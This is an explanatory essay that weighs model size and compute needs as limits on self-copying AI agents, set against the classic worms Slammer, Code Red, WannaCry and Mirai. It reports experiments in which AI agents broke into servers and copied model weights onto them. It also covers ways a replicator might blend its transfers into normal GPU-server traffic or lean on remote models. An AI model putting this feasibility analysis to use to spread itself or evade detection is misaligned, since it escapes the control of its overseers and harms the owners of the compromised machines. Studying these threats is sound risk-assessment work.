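# Model size and computing needs as limits on self-copying AI agents, compared with small computer worms

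## Why the size of a model might stop it spreading like a worm

A computer worm is a program that spreads from machine to machine without a person running it. Four of the best known, Code Red (2001), SQL Slammer (2003), Mirai (2016) and WannaCry (2017), ranged from a few hundred bytes to a few megabytes and ran on the ordinary computers, routers and cameras they infected. An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it run commands, read the results and choose its next step. In the past two years, several research groups have built agents that can copy themselves onto other machines much as a worm does. But each new copy needs the model itself, or at least a connection to a machine that runs it. A capable model fills many gigabytes, far more than any worm, and needs special hardware to work at a useful speed.

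In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within a year AI might be able to hijack the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under common control. According to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), security experts who disagreed argued that models are too big to move around efficiently and could not find enough computing power to run on their own.

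Two specialists had already put this plainly about one experiment. In May 2026 Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, described agents that broke into deliberately vulnerable servers and copied a working model onto them, about 119 GB of it in the largest case. The work came from Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, gave his reaction to The Guardian, in remarks that Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, reproduces. O'Reilly asked people to imagine the noise of pushing 100 GB through a company's network for every machine hacked. For a skilled intruder, he thought, it would be "like walking through a fine china store swinging around a ball and chain". Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence,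 made the comparison with worms directly in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*: "Replicating a full LLM is not like copying a small worm across a network." (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model in all these experiments.)

O'Reilly argued that a large transfer exposes the intruder. Watkins said that a model as powerful as Mythos, which Anthropic had declined to release to the public, could not currently copy itself because it needs too many resources to run. Still, O'Reilly thought the experiment was probably the first time an AI model had exploited vulnerabilities to copy itself onto a new server, and Watkins called it a warning about where existing threats are heading.

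### What has to arrive on the new machine

An agent is built around a model. The model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that training has adjusted, and the file that holds them is called the weights. Inference means running the trained model to produce output in tokens, which are units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. An inference server is a program that loads the weights and answers requests. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It runs the commands the model writes and returns their output to the model.

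The payload is everything that must reach a new machine for a copy to work there. For an ordinary worm, that is more or less the worm itself. For Palisade's agents, it was the weights, the inference server, the harness and the prompt (the written instruction that started the agent), and the weights were by far the largest part. The Anthropic report *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) likewise describes the weights as in effect becoming part of the malware.

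An agent can copy its own weights only if it has access to them. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, such as those in Alibaba's Qwen family. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, runs on the provider's machines, and users reach it over the internet with an account key. When Air and colleagues gave hosted models the task, the agents had to copy the weights of a Qwen model because they had no access to their own. A hosted agent could instead copy only its harness, which is small, and have every copy call the provider, but the copies would then depend on an account that the provider can close.

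A new copy can also download open weights from a public site such as Hugging Face instead of receiving them from the previous machine, as some of Palisade's agents did without any prompting. The download is just as large, but it comes from an address that many legitimate users also download from. Alternatively, the copy can use a model running on another machine. CleverHans, a research site with work from the University of Toronto, has a diagram of such a worm, in which compromised machines with little computing power send their questions to other compromised machines that can run a model.

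The size argument has to cover both agents that bring a model with them and agents that connect to one running elsewhere. An agent that brings its model must copy the model's files to every new machine and have hardware there that can run it. Connecting to a remote model requires very little of each machine, but every copy then relies on a smaller number of computers elsewhere, which somebody has to pay for or steal.

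### How many bytes a model takes

The size of the weights follows from two numbers:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 billion bytes, or 54 GB. At 4 bits each, it takes up 13.5 GB. Storing each parameter in fewer bits is called quantization, and it lowers the model's quality somewhat because each number becomes a coarser approximation of its trained value. Palisade's largest model had 122 billion parameters and took up about 119 GB, or a little under 8 bits per parameter, so it was already about half the size it would have been at 16 bits.

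Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B is one of them, and the "A10B" in its name means that about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters are active at a time. This makes the model faster to run but doesn't make the payload smaller, because the machine has to store all 122 billion parameters in case the next token uses different ones.

A model also needs memory beyond its weights. As it works through a text, it stores intermediate results for every token so far to avoid recalculating them, and this working context grows with the length of the text. An agent's context gets long because the output of every command goes into it. Palisade ran the 122-billion-parameter model on two accelerators with 80 GB of memory each, which left about 40 GB beyond the weights for working context and everything else. Even so, when an agent reached the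 copying stage and then failed, Air and colleagues usually found that the context had overflowed or the transfer had timed out, and they did not attribute these failures to a lack of ability. The failures give the sceptics some support, and they happened on a laboratory network where nobody was trying to stop the transfer.

### Why an ordinary machine will not do

An accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU), with the fast memory and arithmetic that large models need. The memory matters most here because the chip must read every active parameter to produce one token. The speed of one stream of text is therefore at most roughly the memory speed divided by the bytes read per token.

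At 4 bits per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter model has to read 13.5 GB from memory for each token it writes. An ordinary desktop computer reads its main memory at roughly 50 GB a second, which limits it to just under 4 tokens a second. The Nvidia A100, one of the accelerators in Palisade's tests, reads its own memory at about 2,000 GB a second, which limits it to about 150. If an agent had to write 50,000 tokens to break into a machine and set up a copy (an invented but plausible figure), the writing alone would take nearly four hours on the desktop and about six minutes on the A100. It would take much longer on a machine without enough memory to hold the model, because the machine would have to read parameters from disk.

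Machines with such chips are scarce, which is the sceptics' main argument. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press in September that the smart versions of current models need massive data centers just to run, and that very little computing infrastructure anywhere could host them (Boston 25 News, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* he added that agents would have to get advanced chips, which are in short supply and subject to export restrictions, and could not get many without human help. Kevin Hamlen, who directs a cybersecurity institute at the University of Texas at Dallas, thinks the same limit applies to criminals, who pose no such danger until they have enough dedicated computing power for long enough.

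Thickstun's description fits the strongest hosted models but not the smallest model that succeeded in Palisade's tests, which had 27 billion parameters and ran on a single A100, a chip that rents for one or two dollars an hour. He also said that fears of a takeover would feel more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that a model could replicate on other systems. Palisade had published a working demonstration four months earlier, though only against easy targets. Air and colleagues largely agree with him that the necessary hardware is scarce. They write that only a small fraction of servers on the open internet have suitable GPUs, and that finding one that is both reachable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

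### The argument at full strength

Some AI models are small enough to run on a phone, but size could still stop a capable model spreading like a worm. *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, Tom's Hardware's account of Anthropic's October tests, reports that the models that can reliably complete the copying sequence are too large for cheap devices. The open-weight model that succeeded in those tests, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte.

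In this form, the argument depends on a gap between small and large models that could close. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level on their simplified tests by the end of 2026 if improvement continues at its historical rate. Their forecast is an extrapolation, and their company has a stake in the subject. Global News quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who saw a hint of "vendor exaggeration" in their post. Nobody in the dispute seems to think the gap is permanent, and they disagree mostly about how fast it will narrow.

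O'Reilly's noise argument concerns a company network with at least moderate monitoring, where an unexplained 100 GB transfer between machines would surely stand out. But most machines that can run a large model were bought to do so, and Air and colleagues point out that big model transfers and GPU jobs are routine on such servers. The hardware requirement thus pushes a replicator towards the places where its transfers look most normal, which slightly weakens the noise argument. Air and colleagues also compare the 30 to 60 minutes needed per copy with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, a figure from the security firm Mandiant. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, since the 10 days covers intrusions of every kind, most of which don't move anything like 100 GB at each step.

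An ordinary worm carries a fixed way of breaking in, and it stops at any machine without that particular hole. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News that the internet's variety of routers, manufacturers and operating systems is itself a defence, because there is no single system to compromise. That variety is less effective against an agent that can examine an unfamiliar machine and look for a new way in, a prospect that worried Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver when he spoke to Global News. Carrying a 100 GB model is a very cumbersome way to get this flexibility, though it may be the only one available.

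### Five quantities for comparing worms and agents

The same five measurements apply to a worm from 2003 and an agent from 2026.

A host is a machine on which a copy runs or could run, and bytes per copy is the amount of data that must reach each new host. A 400-byte worm fits in a single network packet, which normally holds up to about 1,500 bytes. Palisade's 119 GB is about 300 million times the size of that worm and would fill about 80 million packets. If a copy uses a model running on another machine, only the data that arrives on the new host counts.

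A copy needs certain hardware and software on its host to run. For most classic worms, this is a common operating system or program. An agent that brings its model needs enough accelerator memory for the weights and working context, plus disk space to store the model file.

Time per generation is the time from when a replica (a working copy on a new host) starts running to when its own first copy does. It includes finding and breaking into a target, moving the payload and getting the copy to run. The transfer can take less time than the other steps combined. Moving 119 GB takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit a second, but more than two and a half hours at a tenth of that speed. The doubling time is how long the number of infected hosts takes to double while targets are still plentiful. Differences in generation time compound. If every replica makes one new copy per generation and defenders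 remove none, one copy becomes 1,024 after ten hours with a one-hour generation, but only four with a five-hour generation.

The number of suitable hosts counts machines that an intruder can break into and that also have the hardware a copy needs. Both conditions must hold at once, which shrinks the number quickly. Imagine a million reachable machines, of which one in a hundred has a usable hole. An ordinary worm has 10,000 targets. If only one machine in a thousand also has a large enough accelerator, and the two properties are unrelated, an agent that brings its model has ten, and it runs out of places to go after three or four doublings however fast it copies. (The figures are made up, and the real proportions are hard to know.)

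How easily a self-copying program can be shut down is the hardest factor to quantify. Owners can fight both worms and agents by patching the security hole or cleaning the machine. If an agent uses a hosted model, the provider can also cut off its access, and if it runs on a few stolen GPUs, it stops working when their owners take them back. An agent that carries its own weights has neither weakness, so defenders would have to find and disable every copy.

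## SQL Slammer, Code Red, WannaCry and Mirai: how small worms spread

Shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, the SQL Slammer worm began infecting computers that ran Microsoft's SQL Server database or its smaller relative, the SQL Server Desktop Engine. About six months earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that Slammer exploited, but many owners had not installed it. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that Slammer infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and called it the fastest computer worm in history. By comparison, the AI worm that University of Toronto researchers tested spread over five days. Most of Slammer's speed came from its small size.

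### One packet and no reply

Slammer's program was 376 bytes long, or 404 bytes with packet headers, so each copy fitted in a single packet. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms*, Staniford, Moore and colleagues (2004) found it difficult to see how a worm could be much smaller. Some of the bytes triggered the flaw. The rest located a few functions the worm needed, then repeatedly picked a random internet address and sent the same packet there. The size of a payload depends partly on what the new machine can supply, and Slammer could be this short because the host already had everything else it needed, including the networking code.

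Earlier worms such as Code Red, which attacked Microsoft's web server software in 2001, had to wait for their targets to reply. Code Red used TCP, a protocol in which two machines must set up a connection before any data moves. It ran 99 threads (strands of a program that work side by side), each of which sent a connection request to a random address and then waited for a reply or a timeout. Most random addresses never reply. Slammer used UDP, a simpler protocol that sends data without first setting up a connection. A single packet could infect a vulnerable machine, so Slammer could keep sending copies without waiting for replies. Moore and colleagues therefore describe Code Red as limited by latency, the delay in getting a reply, and Slammer as limited by bandwidth, the amount of data a connection can carry in a given time.

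*Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and Brown, reports roughly 11 probes a second from each machine infected with the Code Red worm. Slammer averaged about 4,000 a second per machine in its early phase, and the fastest machine its investigators observed directly sent 26,000. Each Slammer packet was 404 bytes, or 3,232 bits, so a connection of 100 megabits a second could carry no more than about 31,000 of them each second.

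Scanning like this is wasteful. The internet's main addressing scheme has about 4.3 billion addresses, so if 75,000 of them belonged to vulnerable machines, about one packet in 57,000 would have reached one. An average copy would have had to send about 23 MB to infect one new machine. Sending the whole worm to every address is practical only if the worm is tiny.

### The growth equation

The standard model of a worm's spread is the one that epidemiologists use for a simple infection:

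dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected hosts at time t, dI/dt is the rate at which that number grows, and N is the number of suitable hosts, which for these worms means machines with the flaw. The rate β is the number of new hosts that one infected host infects per unit of time at the start, when nearly all suitable hosts are still uninfected. The factor (1 − I/N) is the share of suitable hosts not yet infected.

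Early in an outbreak, that share is close to 1 and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ β, or about 0.69 ÷ β. Later, more packets reach machines that are already infected, and growth slows toward zero as I approaches N.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted this model to Code Red, writing K for β and working with the infected share I/N. They assumed that N stays fixed, every infected host spreads the worm equally fast, each copy picks its targets at random, and nobody cleans infected machines. None of these assumptions is quite true, but the curve still follows Code Red's first day reasonably well.

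N sets the ceiling on the outbreak, and it also enters β. If a copy tries s random addresses a second, and there are A addresses in all, each try reaches a suitable host with probability N/A, so

β = s × N ÷ A

For a worm that sends itself whole to every address, s depends on the size of the worm. A connection that carries b bits a second can send b ÷ 8B copies a second, where B is the number of bytes per copy. Substituting this gives

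β = bN ÷ 8BA

Doubling the size of the worm halves the infection rate β, so the number of infected machines takes twice as long to double. Halving the number of suitable hosts slows the outbreak by the same amount and also halves the number of machines the worm can infect.

### Slammer's numbers in the equation

With s = 4,000 scans a second, N = 75,000 and A = 4.3 billion, β is 0.070 a second, or 4.2 new hosts a minute. The real worm was faster. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), a preliminary analysis, estimated 7 a minute, give or take one. In the print edition of a later article (running title *Slammer Worm Dissection*, 2003), the same team fitted a curve to early scan records with a rate of 6.7 a minute.

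Part of the gap may come from an underestimate of N, the number of vulnerable machines. The team recorded 74,856 distinct infected addresses in the first 30 minutes and treated this as a lower bound, because mistakes in Slammer's random-number generator kept many copies from ever sending a packet to the addresses the team was watching. At 4,000 scans a second, it would take about 125,000 vulnerable machines to produce a rate of 7 a minute. The first machines infected may also have had unusually fast connections. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

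The preliminary analysis also contains the most often repeated figure about Slammer, a doubling time of 8.5 seconds. This appears to be a slip. With β at 7 a minute, one infected host took an average of 60 ÷ 7, or about 8.5, seconds to infect another. But the newly infected hosts were also spreading the worm during those seconds, so the total doubled sooner. The doubling time was ln 2 ÷ β, or about 6 seconds, and in 8.5 seconds the number of infected machines grew about 2.7 times. In their 2004 paper, Staniford and colleagues, all four of whom had worked on the Slammer analysis, correctly called the 8.5 seconds a "time constant".

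Code Red's usual doubling time of 37 minutes seems to have the same fault. Moore, Shannon and Brown fitted a rate of 1.6 new hosts an hour per infected host. An hour divided by 1.6 is about 37 minutes, but the doubling time at that rate is about 26 minutes. Slammer still comes out about 260 times faster, because both worms' figures contain the same error.

If one machine started the outbreak and β stayed at 7 a minute, the equation predicts that Slammer would infect half of 75,000 hosts after 96 seconds and 90 percent of them in just under two minutes. In reality, scanning peaked after about three minutes, and growth then slowed because the worm had run out of bandwidth.

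The equation treats β as a constant, but Slammer's β fell as the worm spread. If two infected servers in one office shared an internet connection, the second added almost nothing once the first had filled it. At its peak the worm sent more than 55 million scans a second, or about 730 from each of 75,000 machines, less than a fifth of the early average. Staniford and colleagues put the peak traffic at 165 gigabits a second. Some networks shut down under the load, which removed the infected machines behind them from the outbreak.

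Within an hour, many network operators were blocking the port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that Slammer used. But the worm had already infected almost every machine it could before the first filters went up, so the filters only reduced the congestion. Slammer was easy to block because hardly any important traffic used that port. Blocking the ports for web pages or address lookups could have done more harm than the worm.

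Slammer contained no destructive code, and most of the damage came from the congestion it caused. Airlines cancelled flights, some cash machines failed and an emergency call centre lost its data-entry terminals. Nicholas Weaver, one of the investigators, said in an announcement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines.

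### Few targets make a slow worm

Before Slammer, a flaw that affected fewer than about 20,000 machines seemed an unpromising target for a scanning worm, because random scans would rarely find one of them. Moore and colleagues argued that speed had changed this, since a worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 hosts in under an hour. The equation suggests that their estimate was cautious. With N at 20,000 and scanning as fast as in Slammer's first minute, β would be about 1.9 a minute and the doubling time about 22 seconds. The worm would then infect 90 percent of its targets in six or seven minutes if it didn't clog the network first.

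Fast scanning only partly makes up for a shortage of suitable hosts, though. If only 1,000 machines on the whole internet are suitable, a copy that tries 4,000 random addresses a second needs about 18 minutes to find one. At Code Red's 11 probes a second, it needs four and a half days. The shortage therefore slows a randomly scanning worm and also leaves it few machines to infect.

An agent looking for scarce GPU servers would face these odds if it searched blindly, which it probably wouldn't do. Staniford and colleagues pointed out in 2002 that a worm could start from a list of likely targets, and that even an inaccurate list could save most of the searching. A list would shorten the search but wouldn't increase the number of suitable servers.

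### The other three worms

The table puts Slammer beside Code Red, Mirai and WannaCry, using the five quantities and giving doubling time as the measure of speed.

| | Slammer (2003) | Code Red (2001) | Mirai (2016) | WannaCry (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes per copy | 404 | about 4,000 | roughly 100,000 | at least 3.4 million |
| What a host needed | unpatched SQL Server or its Desktop Engine | unpatched Microsoft web server | factory-set password and a supported processor | Windows with a file-sharing flaw |
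| Doubling time | about 6 seconds | about 26 minutes | 76 minutes | perhaps 25 to 50 minutes |
| Hosts infected | at least 75,000 | more than 359,000 | about 600,000 at peak | 200,000 to more than 300,000 |
| What stopped or removed it | patching; port filters cut its traffic | patching, rebooting, a built-in stop date | rebooting, until reinfection | a kill switch in its code |

Code Red infected 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours on 19 July 2001, at a peak of more than 2,000 a minute, and then stopped because its author had programmed it to stop spreading on the 20th. An earlier version had the same size and targets but hardly spread, because its random-number generator started from a fixed value. Every infected machine therefore worked through the same list of addresses and kept trying machines that earlier copies had already tried. Changing how the generator started was enough to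 make the worm spread worldwide.

For Code Red, with 11 probes a second and 359,000 vulnerable machines, the formula for β predicts 3.3 new hosts an hour, about twice the measured rate. For Slammer its prediction was too low. The formula shows which quantities matter, but it won't give an accurate count of vulnerable machines. When Code Red became active again on 1 August, Staniford and colleagues fitted a rate of 0.7 an hour, against 1.8 in their fit for July, and inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems. But Moore, Shannon and Brown counted about 275,000 infected addresses that day, roughly three-quarters of the July figure.

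Code Red's size hardly affected how fast it spread. An infected machine took about 37 minutes on average to find and infect another, and almost all of that time went to searching, since sending the worm's 4 KB takes a few hundredths of a second even at one megabit a second. At that speed, a version a thousand times larger would have taken about half a minute to send, slowing the worm by a percent or two. At one gigabit a second, even the 119 GB payload from Palisade's tests would take less time to send than Code Red spent finding its next machine. Size matters much less for a worm that first searches for machines it can infect and sends its payload only to those than for one that sends itself to every address.

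WannaCry is the best evidence for this, because it was thousands of times larger than Slammer and still spread around the world in hours. The worm encrypted its victims' files and demanded a ransom. It carried a 3.4 MB file, which was that large because it bundled Tor, a program for anonymous communication, along with other tools, according to BAE Systems' *wanacrypt0r ransomworm* (2017). If Slammer had been 3.4 MB and had sent all of itself to every random address, its doubling time would have been about 14 hours. WannaCry sent the large file only to machines it had already broken into, so nearly all of its failed attempts used little data.

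Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack* dates the outbreak from 07:44 to 15:03 UTC on 12 May 2017 and estimates that it affected more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries. The outbreak ended when Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered a web address that the worm's code checked. Copies that could reach the address then stopped spreading and encrypting files.

Kaspersky's *The chronicle of WannaCry* describes tens of thousands of infected systems an hour, but this is a security company's description, not a measured growth curve. The doubling time in the table is inferred from the start, the end and the total. Growing from one machine to 300,000 in seven hours and 19 minutes takes 18 doublings of about 24 minutes each, while starting from a thousand machines takes eight of about 53 minutes. Either could be wrong because the total is uncertain. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017),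 from the company that ran the server behind the registered address, calls the widely reported figure of 200,000 systems conservative, partly because many infected machines can share one public address.

Mirai attacked devices such as cameras, routers, printers and video recorders, mostly by trying a short list of factory-set passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, tracks it over seven months using a block of 4.7 million monitored addresses. The paper reports nearly 65,000 infected devices after 20 hours, a steady population of 200,000 to 300,000 and a peak of about 600,000. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* gives a doubling time of 76 minutes in the early hours. The two agree well, since growing from one device to 65,000 takes 16 doublings, or just over 20 hours at that rate. They aren't independent, however, because Cloudflare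 staff co-wrote the paper.

Antonakakis and colleagues call Mirai "worm-like". Unlike a typical worm, it didn't copy itself directly from one infected device to the next. An infected camera searched for other devices and reported the ones it could log into, and a separate server under the attacker's control then logged in and installed the program. The infected devices therefore needed very little memory or bandwidth, but the botnet relied on a few machines that defenders could in principle find and disconnect. Rebooting a device also removed the program, though a device that kept its factory password could soon be infected again.

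### What a host had to have

Watkins's phrase "a small worm" fits Slammer and Code Red far better than WannaCry, though even WannaCry was tiny compared with a capable AI model. The idea that a classic worm could run on any computer is a more serious mistake, because each of these worms could run only on certain computers.

The Morris worm of November 1988, which Moore, Shannon and Brown describe as the first malicious worm, disabled Sun and VAX computers, both then common in universities. The 99 lines they give as its length cover only the part that fetched the rest. The main program travelled in compiled form, with one version for each machine type, so other computers couldn't run it.

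Slammer was narrower still, infecting only unpatched copies of one company's database product. Code Red needed Microsoft's web server, and its requests crashed or rebooted some routers, printers and modems without infecting them. Code Red II, a later, unrelated worm, exploited the same flaw but worked properly only on Windows 2000 and crashed machines running Windows NT.

Mirai came closest to running on every kind of device, but this took extra work. *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) reports that its operators commonly compile the same code separately for six processor families, including x86, ARM and MIPS. The installing server then checks what kind of device it has reached and sends the matching version. Slides from a talk to NANOG, an association of network operators, show a test in which Mirai failed to infect a Linksys router but succeeded with a cheap camera. The camera then scanned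 for other victims using about 80 kilobits a second, which its owner would be unlikely to notice. Attackers still build botnets from such devices, and Kimwolf is a recent example.

Other victims did notice. The Morris worm brought computers to a halt by using up all their resources, and Slammer used up the full capacity of office connections. Neither worm needed a powerful computer to run. The heavy load came from how each worm behaved once it was running, and an author who wanted a quieter worm could have slowed it down.

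In practice, these worms needed little more than a machine with the right flaw. Any computer that could run Microsoft's database could also run Slammer's 376 bytes of code, so every machine with the flaw was a suitable host. The same was true of Code Red. Mirai had to run on different processors, but its creators could recompile the program for each one. Recompiling would not solve the problem for an AI agent that carries its own model, because many machines may have too little memory to run it.

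## A frontier-sized model: what it takes to move and run

Slammer could infect any machine with an unpatched program, but an agent built on GLM-5.2 would also need each host to hold the model, one of the most capable open-weight models of mid-2026. Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, released the weights on 16 June 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute them. In Z.ai's own tests, the model scored 81.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, against 85.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. A self-copying agent does most of its work at the command line, so GLM-5.2 has roughly the level of ability that people worry about. In Anthropic's October tests, GLM-5.2 directed the copying of a much smaller model. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the target machines could not hold it, according to Tom's Hardware.

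### The size of one copy

Z.ai's GitHub page for the model family, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token. Z.ai offers the weights at 16 bits and at 8 bits per parameter. At 16 bits, they take up 1.49 TB. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, gives 1.51 TB, which matches the exact count of 753,329,940,480 parameters that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports. The difference of about one percent is roughly the size of one of the model's 78 layers, and may be an extra layer that predicts several tokens ahead.

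One 16-bit copy of the model contains as many bytes as 3.7 billion Slammer packets. Slammer could have used that much traffic to send itself to about 86 percent of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses.

Quantization to 4 bits should reduce the weights to 372 GB, and hobbyists report files of about 370 GB. NVIDIA's *When One GPU Isn't Enough* (2026) gives a larger size, about 464 GB, for NVIDIA's own 4-bit version of GLM-5.3, a later release that Z.ai made by training the same base model further. That is 4.9 bits per parameter, probably because the format also stores scaling factors and keeps some parts of the model at higher precision.

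### Moving it

The transfer time in seconds is the number of bytes times eight, divided by the connection's speed in bits per second. For 744 billion parameters, this gives:

| Bits per parameter | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,488 GB | 33 hours | 3.3 hours | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 744 GB | 16.5 hours | 1.7 hours | 10 minutes |
| 4 | 372 GB | 8.3 hours | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |

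Slammer's packet took 32 millionths of a second to send at 100 Mbit/s. But Slammer sent itself to every address it tried, while an agent, like WannaCry, would send its large files only to machines it had already broken into.

If every replica copied itself over a 1 Gbit/s connection, one copy after another, and nothing else took any time, the number of 4-bit copies would double every 50 minutes, compared with 76 minutes for Mirai. At 16 bits it would double every 3.3 hours, and growing from one copy to about a thousand would take a day and a half. Only slow connections seem to prevent fast growth. At 100 Mbit/s, the same growth at 16 bits would take two weeks.

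These times are lower limits. They assume that the copy uses the whole connection, which would be unusual on a working network, and that the new host can store data as fast as it arrives. A conventional hard disk writes about 200 MB a second, so it needs half an hour to store even the 4-bit version, however fast the network is. The host must then load the weights from disk into memory. The agent also has to find and break into the machine first, which could take longer than everything else.

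### Holding it

Servers with eight linked accelerators are a standard product in data centres. Yoneda (2026) used two such servers in *Serving a 754B MoE Model on a Single 8-GPU Node*. One had eight Nvidia H200 chips and 1,128 GB of accelerator memory, and the other had eight newer B200 chips and 1,440 GB. Neither could hold GLM-5.2 at 16-bit precision, which needs 1,488 GB before processing any input.

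vLLM's *GLM 5.2*, a set of instructions from the project behind a popular inference server, treats the 8-bit version of the model as the practical default and lists eight H200s as enough to run it. Using the model's full context of a million tokens takes eight B200s. An older server with eight 80 GB chips has 640 GB in total, so it could hold only a 4-bit version.

The working context also takes up a lot of memory. Yoneda served GLM-5.1, an earlier model of the same size, to 50 users at once from the H200 server. With default settings, each of the eight chips stored an identical copy of the working context. The chips were fast enough, but memory ran short, and a tenth of requests waited 59 seconds or more for their first token. Switching to 4-bit weights and dividing the work differently made room for 3.5 times as much context and cut that wait to 3.8 seconds. The more important result for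 a replicator may be that one server could answer 50 users, since it could presumably also answer dozens of agents running on weaker machines.

A model that should fit on the available hardware may still fail to run. Soon after the release, a user reported on the model's download page that the 8-bit version did not work on H200s with the vLLM release specified in the instructions. An engineer would fix this in an afternoon, but a new replica would depend on the agent installing it to do so.

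### Why the chips need fast links

Several chips usually share a model by splitting every layer between them. Each chip computes its part of a step, and the chips then combine their results before any can start the next step. This typically happens twice per layer, or about 156 times per token in a model with 78 layers.

The chips exchange little data each time, but the delays add up. If each exchange takes half a millisecond, as it might on an office network, the exchanges alone take 78 milliseconds per token, which limits the model to about 13 tokens a second. Between two machines 30 milliseconds apart on the internet, one token would take almost five seconds. Inside an eight-chip server, an exchange takes a few millionths of a second.

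NVIDIA's example is the smallest arrangement of this kind. A DGX Station is a deskside computer whose one large accelerator has 252 GB of fast memory, too little for the 464 GB version of GLM-5.3. NVIDIA joined two of them with network hardware that lets one machine read the other's accelerator memory directly. They produced 608 tokens a second when handling 16 requests at once, or about 38 for each. With 32 requests, the total fell to 385 and the average request took more than seven minutes, probably because the weights leave only about 40 GB of the combined memory free.

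Machines with slow links between them can still share a model if each holds a block of consecutive layers and passes its result on once per token. Each token then crosses the network only a few times. The machines work in turn, so most of them are idle at any moment when the model generates a single stream of text. An agent could therefore spread a large model over poorly connected machines if it accepted a low speed.

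### The speed limit set by memory

Written out as a formula, the memory limit on one stream of text is:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

GLM-5.2 has 40 billion active parameters, so generating each token requires reading 40 GB from memory at 8 bits per parameter, or 20 GB at 4 bits. An H200 reads its memory at 4,800 GB a second, and a server with eight of them reads at 38,400 GB a second. At 8 bits, the server's limit is 960 tokens a second if the chips divide every layer perfectly, and 120 if they hold separate blocks of layers and run one after another.

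Real servers run well below this. Yoneda aimed for 50 milliseconds per token for each user, or about 20 tokens a second. The H200 server was about 4 milliseconds per token too slow, while the B200 server met the target with 90 users. At 20 tokens a second, an agent that has to write 50,000 tokens to break into a machine and set up a copy needs about 42 minutes. That token count was an assumption, but it looks reasonable because GLM-5.2 wrote an average of 43,000 tokens per task in the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, according to a measurement Willison quotes.

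The limit applies to each stream, so a server's total output can exceed it. The 90 users on the B200 server together received at least 1,800 tokens a second, because a chip can read some parameters once and use them for many requests. GLM-5.2 can also guess several tokens ahead and check them together, which saves some reading for a single user. The saving is smaller in a mixture-of-experts model, because different tokens need different parts of the weights.

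### Running it on an ordinary machine

An office desktop that reads its main memory at 50 GB a second could generate at most 2.5 tokens a second at 4 bits, and only if all 372 GB of weights fit in memory. A typical desktop has 16 or 32 GB, so it would have to read most of the parameters needed for each token from disk. A good solid-state drive reads about 5 GB a second, which lowers the limit to 0.25 tokens a second. At that speed, writing 50,000 tokens would take more than two days.

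Tabbit reposts a Reddit test in which a machine with 132 GB of memory and no GPU ran GLM-5.2 from a fast drive. Its speed rose from about 0.03 tokens a second to about 0.15 after several rounds of short prompts, and to about 0.22 with further use, because the program kept the most frequently used parts of the model in memory. By then, 71 percent of the parts it needed were already in memory, up from 21 percent at the start, but an office machine could keep far fewer there. Even at the test's best speed, 50,000 tokens would take 63 hours.

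Machines with a lot of ordinary memory do better. SlavikF's *Performance report UD-Q3_K_XL on RTX 5090 + 384GB DDR5* describes a workstation with 384 GB of main memory and one high-end gaming GPU. It ran a version of the model with about 3 bits per parameter at 4.2 tokens a second. The formula gives a limit of roughly 20 if all the machine's memory channels were in use, about five times the measured speed. The machine also read its prompt at only 15 tokens a second, which slows an agent badly because it must read the output of every command it runs. At that rate, 100,000 tokens of output would take nearly two hours to read.

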